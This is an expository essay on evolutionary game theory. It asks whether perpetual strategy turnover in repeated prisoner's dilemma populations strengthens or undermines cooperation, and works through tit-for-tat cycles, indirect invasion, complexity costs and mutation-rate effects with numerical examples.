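# Does keeping multi-agent populations from settling make cooperation robust or brittle?

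## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent learning both study populations whose members change their behaviour according to how well it works for them. Some of these populations converge, meaning that their mix of strategies stops changing apart from small noise. Others never settle. Their strategies may rise and fall in cycles, new strategies may keep appearing, or a designer may deliberately keep disrupting the mix. It is disputed whether this continued change makes cooperation more robust or more brittle, and there are decent arguments on both sides.

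A population may settle into universal defection, which can last indefinitely because a lone cooperator only loses by cooperating. Settled cooperation can also fail, because agents that have met only cooperators for a long time have no reason to keep the habit of retaliating and may be unable to resist the first exploiter that arrives. These risks suggest that some turnover is healthy. But a cooperative norm, meaning a widely shared pattern of conditional behaviour that sustains cooperation and penalises defection, works only if agents can roughly predict how their partners will respond. If strategies turn over constantly, the norm may never last long enough to be of much use.

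### Games and strategies

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds the condition R > (T + S)/2, which stops two players in a repeated game from doing better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

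One special case is the donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (2023) describes as the most basic model of reciprocity. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A defector does neither. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The examples below use b = 3 and c = 1, which gives payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

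In a single round, each player does better by defecting. Repeating the game can change that, provided the players do not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Modellers therefore assume that after every round another follows with probability δ, so a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ = 0.9.

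A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks each move from the history so far. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With ten rounds on average, the row strategy can expect these totals against the column strategy:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 20 | −10 | 20 |
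| ALLD | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| TFT | 20 | −1 | 20 |

ALLD earns 3 from a TFT player in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two TFT players earn 20 each, so a single defector among TFT players does badly. A single TFT player among defectors also does badly, earning −1 against each of them while they earn 0 against each other. With these payoffs, TFT has to reach about 6% of the population before it earns more than ALLD. In general, TFT can resist invasion by ALLD when δ is greater than c/b, which is one third here.

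TFT does worse when players make mistakes. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep retaliating in turn until another accident changes the pattern. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that in the long run the pair earn no more than two players who toss a coin for every move. In the example, that is 1 per round instead of 2. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) reduces the damage by forgiving some defections at random. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S), so two players using it return to cooperation soon after a mistake.

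In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated evolving populations of probabilistic strategies, and win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well. One advantage is that it exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC). If it defects against ALLC by accident and earns T, it keeps defecting, whereas TFT cannot tell ALLC from another TFT player. Win-stay lose-shift is vulnerable to unconditional defectors (ALLD) because it cooperates with them every second round. ALLD then earns b/2 per round, which is more than the b − c earned by each player in a cooperating pair if b is less than 2c.

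### What it means to settle

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. All-TFT and all-ALLD are both Nash equilibria of the ten-round game above, so we cannot use the concept to predict which one a population will reach. At a Nash equilibrium, a newcomer may also do exactly as well as the residents and can then spread by luck.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter test in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Write π(s, m) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy m. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, one of two conditions holds:

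- π(s, s) > π(m, s), so that the mutant does worse against residents than residents do against each other; or
- π(s, s) = π(m, s) and π(s, m) > π(m, m), so that the mutant ties against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

Defection passes the test in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. TFT fails it in the repeated game because ALLC ties with TFT on both counts (every relevant entry in the table is 20). ALLD also fails, because it ties with a strategy that defects first and then copies its partner. That strategy always defects, whether it plays against ALLD or itself. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, start from the result that no strategy passes in the repeated game. They add that every equilibrium there is open to indirect invasion, in which a mutant that only ties spreads by chance and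 lets in another that could not have entered alone.

The ESS is a static test. It identifies states that resist invasion and leaves open how a population would get to one. The replicator equation supplies the movement. In its one-generation form, a strategy with share x and fitness f has, in the next generation, the share

x′ = x · f / F

where F is the average fitness of the population. Strategies that do better than average grow and the rest shrink. When the steps are small the equation becomes, up to a change in the speed of time, dx/dt = x(f − F).

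In this example of the one-shot donation game, half the population cooperates, and everyone has a base fitness of 2 so that no fitness is negative. Everyone meets cooperators half the time and defectors half the time, so cooperators have a fitness of 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and defectors have 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. The average is 3, so the new share of cooperators is 0.5 × 2.5/3, or about 42%. After one more step it is 33%. The average payoff from the game falls from 1.00 to 0.83 and then 0.66, even though the more successful strategy grows at every step.

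The equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent at the start. A population made up entirely of cooperators therefore stays cooperative forever, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even though a single defector would begin its collapse. A model can appear stable simply because it leaves out the strategy that would destabilise it. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) argue that modellers usually pick a few strategies by hand, and that cooperation that evolves within the chosen set may break down once mutants come from outside it. When they replaced the set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT with every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, the level of cooperation dropped modestly.

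### Three things that pass for non-convergence

People describe quite different processes as a failure to converge, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the others.

Some populations cycle among a fixed set of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the model case, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, and none is evolutionarily stable. This arrangement is called cyclic dominance. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews well-mixed models of it. Depending on the rules, a population in these models can follow closed loops whose size depends on where it started, or it can swing ever closer to the extremes, with each strategy in turn taking over almost the whole population.

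Mutation, in which individuals randomly switch strategy, changes the result again. In one of these models, the winner of an encounter removes the loser at rate p, and survivors reproduce into the empty space at rate q. The population cycles steadily if the mutation rate is below pq/(6(p + 3q)) and settles at equal shares if it is above. When p and q are both 1, this threshold is 1/24. Random switching can therefore stop a cycle as well as sustain one, and the mix of strategies can stay constant while individuals keep changing theirs. Without mutation, chance fluctuations in a finite population eventually eliminate two of the three strategies, after a time roughly proportional to the number of individuals.

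Other populations face an unending supply of new strategies, so their behavior need not repeat. Even if strategies can remember only the last three rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are 2^70 of them, more than a billion trillion. García and van Veelen argue that, without a finite limit on strategies, populations wander between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. They also argue that greater cognitive sophistication does not remove this instability, and that it affects the level of cooperation less than the way mutation or exploration works.

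Finally, a designer can maintain variety deliberately, for instance by training an agent against many different partners. The agent's own policy may still converge, even though its partners vary. If the agent then cooperates reliably, that is a reason to vary its partners, but it gives little evidence about whether a population left to cycle by itself would also cooperate reliably.

### The Red Queen

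Much of the writing on perpetual change borrows a name from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. In a 1973 paper, Van Valen plotted the survival of many groups of organisms in the fossil record. The curves implied that within a group, the chance of extinction was about the same however long a species or genus had already existed. This was odd, because older lineages ought to be safer if evolution makes organisms better adapted.

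Van Valen's explanation was that each species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. A predator gets faster, its prey gets better at hiding, and neither is safer than before. The name comes from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". According to Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, and Van Valen founded a journal to publish it.

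Palaeontologists have disputed the fossil pattern for decades. A University of Zurich study of 20,000 shark and ray fossils from the past 145 million years found that younger species were more likely to die out (reported in Nautilus, *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do With a Species Extinction*, 2025). The mechanism proposed to explain the pattern has better support. In *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues find support for it in many pairs of natural enemies and distinguish several forms. Parasites may track whichever host type is common, so that each type becomes common and then rare in turn. Both sides may escalate a single trait, as in an arms race. Or the victim may keep evolving in new directions while its exploiter evolves to follow. A pair can also switch between forms. One bacterium and the virus that infects it escalated for a time, then switched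 to a turnover of types once more resistance would have done the bacterium more harm than good.

As the idea spread to economics, robotics and computer models, people used the term more loosely. Readers at first took the "running" to mean change without bound, but Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, observe that researchers now apply the term to oscillations as well. Designers of coevolutionary algorithms, in which candidate solutions evolve against one another, usually use it to describe a problem. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) write that competitive pressure can preserve diversity and keep a population from settling too early on one solution, but can also trap the population in a loop where every improvement is temporary.

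Cooperation does not fit easily into this framework. Van Valen's picture was zero-sum, with one species' gain matched by another's loss, and Brockhurst and colleagues find that perpetual coevolution arises most readily between antagonists. In a social dilemma, by contrast, everyone can gain or lose together. The average payoff in the donation game can range from 0 to b − c. Red Queen dynamics may explain why a population of cooperators and exploiters keeps changing, but they give no reason to expect the changes to favour cooperation.

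### How designers keep a population moving

The simplest way to keep a population from settling is random exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries a strategy or action at random instead of the one that has worked best. The equivalent in evolutionary models is mutation. García and Traulsen describe a standard version in which one individual reproduces at a time, fitter individuals are more likely to be chosen, and the offspring takes a random strategy with probability μ. One of their illustrations uses a population of 20 and a μ of 0.001. When μ is tiny, the population is nearly uniform most of the time and new strategies rarely take over, whereas a large μ keeps many strategies present at once, which changes which ones do best.

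A designer can also keep an archive of past opponents and make new agents play against them. Training leagues develop this idea further. Replacing members removes what the departing agents had learned about their partners, and each newcomer has to learn it from scratch. When agents learn at different speeds, some adapt while others barely change. Changing the payoffs or the environment makes old habits unprofitable even when no partner has changed.

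These methods do not all have the same effect. An archive adds variety to the opposition, but it also punishes an agent for forgetting how to beat earlier strategies, which can damp a cycle. Unequal speeds can backfire. Shi and colleagues describe "detachment", in which one population gets so far ahead that its opponents can no longer tell a slightly better move from a slightly worse one, so they drift.

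Their own remedy favours stability. They score each agent partly against a fixed reference individual, which they update only when progress against it seems genuine. In three-strategy rock-paper-scissors, adding the reference to the same evolutionary algorithm cut the final error from about 0.088 to 0.0005. In Stag Hunt, a game where two players do best by both choosing the risky cooperative option, it made no visible difference, and both versions ended with cooperation probabilities of about 0.99 and 1.00. The comparison shows little more than that damping the motion helped in the game with a cycle.

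### Four measures of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things, and a population can look good on one measure while failing on another.

Average cooperation is the share of moves that are cooperative, taken over all agents and all periods. Average payoff should be measured too, because agents may cooperate at a high rate and still lose much of the benefit to punishment or to monitoring each other. In the plain donation game the two measures move together, because the average payoff is the cooperation rate times b − c.

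An average cooperation rate doesn't show how the bad periods are distributed. Suppose three populations each play the donation game for 100 periods, and any period with less than 50% cooperation counts as part of a collapse.

| Cooperation over 100 periods | Average | Lowest point | Longest collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% in every period | 74% | 74% | none |
| 90% for four periods, then 10% for one, repeated | 74% | 10% | 1 period |
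| 90% for 80 periods, then 10% for 20 | 74% | 10% | 20 periods |

All three populations have the same average cooperation and the same average payoff, 1.48 per period. But in the third, an agent that joins at period 81 and stays for ten periods earns only 0.2 per period and never sees the norm. If agents must average at least 1 per period over any five consecutive periods to stay in business, the first two populations survive and the third does not. The second measure is therefore how deep the collapses go and how long they last.

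The last row also shows what goes wrong when an experiment stops early. Anyone who watched only the first 80 periods would report 90% cooperation and no collapse. García and van Veelen describe a real case, an early simulation in which cooperation emerged from a population of defectors. Most runs lasted 200 generations and none lasted more than 1,000, which was too short to show whether cooperation would later break down. Another study ran for up to 90,000 generations and did find cycles of cooperation and defection.

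To measure recovery after disturbance, researchers shock the population deliberately, such as by adding defectors, removing the agents that punish, or making every move go wrong for a while. They then record whether cooperation returns to its earlier level and how long that takes. A population may be hard to disrupt yet unable to recover, as TFT players would be if defectors pushed them below the 6% they need in the earlier example. Another may collapse after a small shock and rebuild within a few generations. Which is preferable depends on how much damage a collapse does while it lasts.

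The fourth measure is performance with unfamiliar partners, tested by pairing agents from the population with agents they have never met, preferably ones that learned in a different way. Success within the training population is a poor guide to this performance. TFT became famous by winning a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, but García and Traulsen stress how much that victory depended on which other strategies were entered; TFT never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot win any single match. They expect the same difficulty with artificial agents, since the companies that deploy them are unlikely to disclose how they work, and an agent may meet partners built to deviate in ways that its training population never tried.

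## Cycles of cooperation and defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When mutations are rare, a finite population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with only the strategies ALLD, TFT and ALLC tends to cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD.

TFT players can take over from defectors once chance has produced enough of them to profit from meeting each other. In a TFT population, ALLC players earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers drift randomly. Anything that handicaps TFT pushes those numbers up, such as mistakes, which make TFT players retaliate against each other, or the effort of watching the partner, which ALLC players can skip. Once ALLC players are common, defectors can exploit them.

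Escaping defection depends heavily on luck. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that in a population of 100 whose members occasionally make mistakes, a single TFT mutant takes over from defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a mutant with no advantage. On average, it therefore takes about 77 TFT mutants for one to succeed.

### The cycle in numbers

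The example in this section uses the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Multiplying each expected total by 1 − δ, which is 0.1 here, turns it into an average per round. ALLD earns 5 from TFT in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The full set of averages for the row strategy is:

| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
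|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

If a share x of the population plays TFT and the rest play ALLD, TFT earns 0.9 + 2.1x and ALLD earns 1 + 0.4x. TFT does better once x exceeds about 6%. That takes three TFT players in a population of 20, which can easily arise by chance, and 61 in a population of 1,000.

Suppose everyone plays TFT or ALLC, with a share y playing ALLC. They all earn 3. A lone defector earns 1.4(1 − y) + 5y = 1.4 + 3.6y, which is more than 3 if y is above about 44%. Longer games raise this threshold only slightly, to a limit of 50% as the continuation probability approaches 1, because a defector can exploit an ALLC player for the whole game.

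Above 44%, defectors can enter, but they may not be able to stay. They grow mostly at the expense of ALLC players, and when those run out they are left facing TFT. The replicator equation shows who wins. Let u be the number of TFT players per ALLC player and w the number of ALLD players per ALLC player. If we measure time on a clock that runs in proportion to the share of defectors, the equation becomes

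du/dτ = 0.9u and dw/dτ = w − 1.6u + 2,

with the solution

w = (w₀ + 2 − 16u₀)e^τ + 16u₀e^(0.9τ) − 2.

The term in e^τ grows fastest, so defectors win if its coefficient is positive and die out if it is negative. When defectors start out very rare, they win only if ALLC players outnumber TFT players by more than eight to one, which means ALLC must make up more than about 89% of the population.

Between 44% and 89%, cooperation collapses and then recovers. Starting from 80% ALLC, 19% TFT and 1% ALLD, the defectors climb to about 81% of the population before TFT drives them out and ends up with more than 99%. This is a severe collapse by the second of the four measures, but it also removes nearly all the unconditional cooperators who made it possible, leaving the population much better defended than before. A small population might not recover, since chance could eliminate the remaining TFT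 players while defectors are common.

### How long the population spends at each stage

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied these three strategies in finite populations with mutation and selection. Every strategy mutates into each of the other two with the same probability, and the model subtracts a small amount from TFT's payoff because its rule is more complicated. With this deduction, ALLC does strictly better than TFT in a population of TFT players. That leaves ALLD as the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy against which every deviator does strictly worse. The classical theory, which assumes an infinite population, therefore predicts defection.

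The population cycles instead of settling, and it can spend essentially all of its time at tit-for-tat (TFT), even though TFT isn't an equilibrium of the model.

A population spends longer at stages that are harder to leave, and *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) uses this to explain the result. TFT has to pass a threshold share before it beats ALLD, but in a small population playing long games that threshold can be less than one individual. In that case every TFT mutant starts with an advantage, and the population leaves defection quickly. It leaves TFT more slowly because ALLC's only advantage over TFT is the small cost it avoids.

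If the cost instead stays fixed as the population grows, more TFT players are needed to pass the threshold, and that many are less and less likely to appear by chance. The population then spends more time at ALLD than anywhere else. Van Veelen and García conclude that adjusting the cost and the population size can make the population cooperate or defect almost all the time. We can therefore infer very little about average cooperation from the existence of a cycle.

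*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses the replicator equation to analyse endlessly repeated games in infinite populations, where chance plays no role. Without mutation, defectors almost always die out if TFT has no cost, but ALLD eventually takes over if TFT has any cost at all. Mutation keeps resupplying the missing strategies and can replace ALLD's takeover with a stable cycle that includes substantial cooperation. Mutation from one strategy to one other is enough, and each of the six possible pairings can produce such a cycle for some combinations of cost and mutation rate. In at least one of these cases, though, universal defection remains stable alongside the cycle, so a large enough shock could still end cooperation for good.

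The choice of strategies also favours cooperation. García and Traulsen point out that two of the three strategies are cooperative, so cooperators are bound to outnumber defectors when selection is weak and the mix is close to random. They consider the model a nice illustration of cycles but a problematic explanation of why cooperation evolves. In their wider set of strategies, some that modellers would normally discard did well. For example, a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects could be about as common as ALLD.

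### Irregular swings and growing memories

With more strategies available, the population may not cycle regularly. Nowak and Sigmund reported in 1993 that populations using simple rules based on the previous round can oscillate chaotically, with the level of cooperation jumping up and down unpredictably. A small, steady supply of mutants was sometimes enough to keep a population from converging when it otherwise would have. In such a population, the length of one spell of cooperation is a poor predictor of the length of the next.

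Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model, which Arthur describes in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, let strategies become more complex. A fixed number of players all play each other, and the successful ones replicate while the unsuccessful ones disappear. Players sometimes make mistakes. Mutations can change a strategy's instructions and occasionally lengthen its memory, so that it can respond to more of the preceding moves.

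Lindgren's long runs continued to show cycles of cooperation and defection even when players could remember up to five moves, so longer memories did not protect cooperation permanently. Shannon, in *Generic Behavior in the Lindgren Non-Spatial Model of Iterated Two Player Games*, later varied the model's parameters and found the same pattern of long periods of little change broken by sudden upheavals across a wide range of values. The pattern disappeared when Shannon switched adaptation off, so random drift alone doesn't account for it.

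### Why every equilibrium has a way out

Simulations can't rule out that some untested strategy would last forever. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is open to indirect invasion through a neutral mutant, one that ties with the residents, if the continuation probability is high enough. The result also holds for other repeated games if individual and collective interests conflict in the underlying game.

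Selection does not preserve behaviour that residents never have to use. In a TFT population, a mutant that has lost the ability to retaliate does as well as the residents until a defector arrives. The collapse that follows is a failure with an unfamiliar partner, the fourth measure, and it happens because the population did so well on the first.

Indirect invasion works on defectors as well. García and van Veelen give an example that starts from a population of ALLD:

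1. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) appears. It defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so it ties with ALLD and can spread by drift.
2. A strategy they call CTFT appears. It cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and then copies its partner. STFT answers its opening cooperation in the second round, and from then on they both cooperate.

With the payoffs in this section's example, CTFT averages 0.81 per round against ALLD and 2.7 against STFT. Residents earn 1, so CTFT can enter once STFT makes up about 10% of the population. If ALLD then disappears, CTFT and STFT settle at roughly 89% and 11% of the population, with an average payoff of about 2.97 out of a possible 3.

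The 10% that STFT needs is much less than the 44% that ALLC needs on the way from TFT to defection. Under pure drift, a mutant that starts as a single copy has a 1/k chance of reaching k copies before it dies out. In a population of 100, the chance is about one in ten for STFT and one in 45 for ALLC. These are only two of many routes, and on both the right second mutant has to appear while the neutral one is still common. Still, indirect invasion does not inherently favour the collapse of cooperation over its recovery.

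One could object that the players in García and van Veelen's proof never make mistakes. If they did, even a population of cooperators would sometimes have to retaliate, and a mutant that had lost the ability to retaliate would no longer be exactly neutral. But mistakes didn't stop the cycles in Lindgren's model, and in a TFT population they give ALLC an advantage instead of leaving it neutral.

### What open-ended simulations found

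Even though a way out has been proved to exist, a population might practically never find it, because the two mutants needed might be so rare among the infinitely many possible strategies that they almost never appear in the right order. García and van Veelen therefore ran simulations with finite-state machines, with no upper limit on the number of states. Each state has a move to play and a rule for which state comes next after each possible move by the partner. ALLC and ALLD need one state each, and TFT needs two.

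The simulations started with everyone playing ALLD. In each generation, players met in random pairs, and each member of the next generation inherited its strategy from a parent chosen with probability proportional to payoff. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or redirect a transition. In runs with populations of 512 and 1,024, a continuation probability of 0.75 and one mutation per 10,000 individuals, average payoffs kept moving between the levels for defection and cooperation.

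To find out why, they had to distinguish real departures from the mutants that constantly appeared and failed. They disregarded the rarest strategies, up to a tenth of the population, and tracked which strategies made up the rest. They also wrote an algorithm that calculates the best reply to any machine. A machine is a Nash equilibrium if it earns as much against itself as the best reply earns against it.

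Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, but they repeatedly left one and settled at another. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of these departures in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In an indirect invasion, a mutant that is harmless by itself undermines an equilibrium that had resisted direct invasion, often for a long time.

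The discoverers of these cycles were at first fairly optimistic about cooperation. In an early version of the work, *In and Out of Equilibrium*, van Veelen and García (2010) stressed that paths generally lead towards more cooperation as well as less. They expected populations to be, on average, "(somewhat) reciprocal and (reasonably) cooperative", because reciprocal strategies are stepping stones out of defection and also have to erode before defection can return.

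*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), by van Veelen, García, Rand and Nowak, simulated populations in which any finite-state machine could be a strategy. When players met at random, the population oscillated between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. Repetition alone therefore produced a fairly low average level of cooperation, although cooperation always returned eventually.

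But combining repetition with a little population structure led to high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies. The model represents this structure as assortment, meaning that players are more likely to meet others with the same strategy than under random matching.

The running example suggests why so little assortment is enough. If each player meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, a rare TFT player among defectors earns 3r + 0.9(1 − r), which exceeds 1 once r is above 4.8%. TFT can then invade ALLD without relying on chance. Assortment of 5% barely protects existing cooperation, since the share of ALLC that lets defectors in rises only from 44% to 47%. In this example, a small amount of assortment helps almost entirely by speeding up the recovery of cooperation.

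### When complicated strategies cost more

All of this changes if complexity lowers a strategy's payoff. Van Veelen and García studied that case in a 2012 working paper, published in its final form in 2019. They subtract an amount k from a player's payoff for every state in its machine. With any positive k, however small, ALLD becomes evolutionarily stable and has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that any mutant strategy has to exceed before it can grow. STFT, for instance, is no longer neutral among defectors, because its second state lowers its payoff and brings no benefit there.

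Cooperative equilibria have no such protection. TFT is no longer an equilibrium, because its retaliating state goes unused against other TFT players and ALLC gets a higher payoff by dropping that state. A cooperative strategy can survive only if it uses all its states when it plays against itself, and Van Veelen and García prove that it must therefore begin by defecting.

In the running example, one qualifying strategy defects in the first two rounds, then cooperates, and starts over if its partner defects. Two such players average 2.62 per round before costs, while two TFT players would get 3. The opening defections lower the payoff but keep the punishment in use. Even so, a mutant can arise that has the same three states but continues to cooperate after a defection. It has the same cost and behaves identically among residents, so it can drift in. ALLD averages 4.24 against this mutant.

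In the simulations, the level of cooperation depended on the size of k, the cost per state, although from the equilibria alone one would expect defection to win in the long run whenever k is above zero. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and games that never end, a cost of 0.1 per state nearly eliminated cooperation. Smaller costs allowed more cooperation, and as k approached zero, average cooperation approached its level without costs.

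The invasion barrier remains even when the cost is removed. In the running example, TFT needs a share of about 12% among defectors to spread when it bears an extra cost of 0.1 per round, and about 6% when it doesn't. A very small cost makes STFT and similar mutants almost neutral, so they can drift in by chance despite the handicap and let a cooperative strategy follow. Chance matters less in a large population, where selection acts on even tiny differences in payoff. When van Veelen and García held the cost at 0.01 and the continuation probability at 0.85, larger populations cooperated less.

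## Frequent mutation as a support for cooperation

The cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back appears when mutations are so rare that each mutant usually takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. Modellers often assume this because it makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) dropped the assumption, partly because people in experiments try random strategies much more often than it implies. They found that frequent mutation can greatly increase cooperation, even when the benefit of cooperating is only slightly larger than the cost.

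### The model

Players meet in an endlessly repeated donation game with a benefit of b = 1 and a cost c between 0 and 1. Each has a reactive strategy (p, q), where p is the probability of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and q is the probability of cooperating after the partner has defected. ALLD is (0, 0), ALLC is (1, 1), TFT is (1, 0) and GTFT is (1, q) with some q above zero. Against a partner who plays (p′, q′), a player with strategy (p, q) cooperates in the long run in a share

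[q + q′(p − q)] / [1 − (p − q)(p′ − q′)]

of all rounds. The player's payoff per round is the partner's cooperation rate minus c times the player's own.

Everyone plays everyone else, and then each player may revise their strategy. With probability u, the mutation rate, the player picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise the player looks at one randomly chosen role model and copies that person's strategy with probability

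1/[1 + exp(β(π_F − π_R))]

where π_F is the player's own average payoff and π_R is the role model's. The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs matter. Most of the simulations use β = 10 and a population of 100. A player then copies a role model who earns 0.1 more with a probability of 73%, one who earns the same with 50%, and one who earns 0.1 less with 27%.

### How cooperation depends on the mutation rate

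When u = 1, everyone picks strategies at random and the cooperation rate is exactly 50%. As u falls, cooperation first drops towards zero. It then rises steeply once u is below about 0.1, peaks at around 0.01, and falls back towards zero at around 0.0001. Tkadlec and colleagues call the dip the "valley" and the peak the "hump".

Mutation helps most when the cost of cooperating is high relative to the benefit. If mutations are very rare, there is little cooperation once the cost is more than half the benefit. With a mutation rate of 0.01, populations of 50 or more can still maintain substantial cooperation above that threshold. In a population of 100, the best mutation rates are 0.01 to 0.03 for reactive strategies and 0.03 to 0.05 for memory-one strategies, which respond to the player's own last move as well as the co-player's.

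The same pattern appeared when players could choose among all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds. At low costs they cooperated even with rare mutations, and at very high costs they hardly cooperated at all. At costs in between, they needed an intermediate mutation rate to cooperate. This may explain why several earlier studies that varied the mutation rate noticed no benefit, since many of them used payoffs that favour cooperation anyway.

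### Two effects of a steady supply of mutants

To find the cause, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT strategy that forgives 10% of defections. With c = 0.7, the row strategy earns the following per round:

| | against ALLD | against GTFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALLC | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The valley follows from the payoffs in the table. When mutation keeps the three strategies equally common, ALLD earns 0.37 on average, GTFT 0.18 and ALLC −0.03. Lowering the mutation rate slightly below 1 gives selection some influence, and selection favours ALLD at this mix.

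At mutation rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, most players use GTFT and the cooperation rate is about 0.9. At rates of 0.004 or less, almost everyone plays ALLD almost all the time.

One reason is that frequent mutation makes it easier for a population to leave defection. GTFT earns more than ALLD only once it makes up about 26% of the population. When u = 0.04, mutation maintains about four GTFT players in a population of 100 defectors, even though selection keeps removing them. Their number can then rise by chance from four to the threshold. When u = 0.004, the average is only 0.4, so most GTFT mutants appear alone and disappear.

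Mutation also stops cooperators from becoming too lenient. Without defectors, ALLC can spread by drift among GTFT players, as it does among TFT players, and ALLD can invade once ALLC passes about 22%. But if a share d of the population defects, GTFT earns 0.63d more than ALLC because it mostly refuses to cooperate with defectors. Selection therefore acts against ALLC even if mutation supplies only a few defectors.

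If we ignore chance and follow only the average changes in the model, the population can rest at about 85% GTFT, 12% ALLC and 3% ALLD when u = 0.04. A small disturbance to this mix almost disappears within ten generations. Constant mutation therefore holds the population near a cooperative state here rather than driving it around a cycle.

With u = 0.004, the calculation gives a similar share of ALLC, but the balance now depends on an average of 0.3 defectors in a population of 100. Most generations contain no defectors, so nothing opposes the drift towards ALLC. In a population of 1,000, the same mutation rate would maintain about three defectors, and chance would have less effect.

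Tkadlec and colleagues confirmed the role of ALLC by replacing it with a second copy of ALLD. Cooperation was then high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, even though two thirds of the mutants were defectors. They also proved that in large populations with very rare mutations and only ALLD and GTFT, cooperation approaches 100% if q is below (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is about 0.18 in this example. Adding ALLC makes cooperation approach zero, whatever c and q are. The chance that a GTFT mutant takes over from ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows, while an ALLC mutant takes over from GTFT with probability 1/N, where N is the population size. Defectors can then easily replace ALLC.

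Tkadlec and colleagues doubt that a known oddity of rock-paper-scissors, in which giving one strategy a higher payoff can make it rarer, fully explains their results. Their three strategies do not form a true rock-paper-scissors cycle, because ALLD and GTFT each resist the other when common, and GTFT and ALLC are neutral. Frequent mutation does seem to help defectors directly, by supplying them with players to exploit.

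Mutants can have some effect without passing on their strategies. In another version of the model, players sometimes follow a random strategy, but anyone who imitates them copies their usual one. In the three-strategy model, this variation could replace mutation when c = 0.6, but it never raised cooperation above 50% when c = 0.7. Random behaviour therefore provides only part of mutation's benefit when cooperators have to give up more.

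### How long collapses last

A population could average a cooperation rate of 0.9 and still go through long collapses in cooperation. At intermediate mutation rates, the three-strategy population is most often near GTFT, but it also settles, less often, near ALLD.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, measured how long populations stay cooperative or defective. The players used memory-one strategies in a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.95. Nowak counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%, and as defective from when it fell below 10% until it rose above 30%. The gaps between these thresholds prevent small fluctuations from counting as collapses or recoveries.

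Populations recovered from defection much faster when mutations were more frequent. When mutations were rare, spells of defection lasted about 270,000 generations in a population of 100 and about 80,000 in a population of 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

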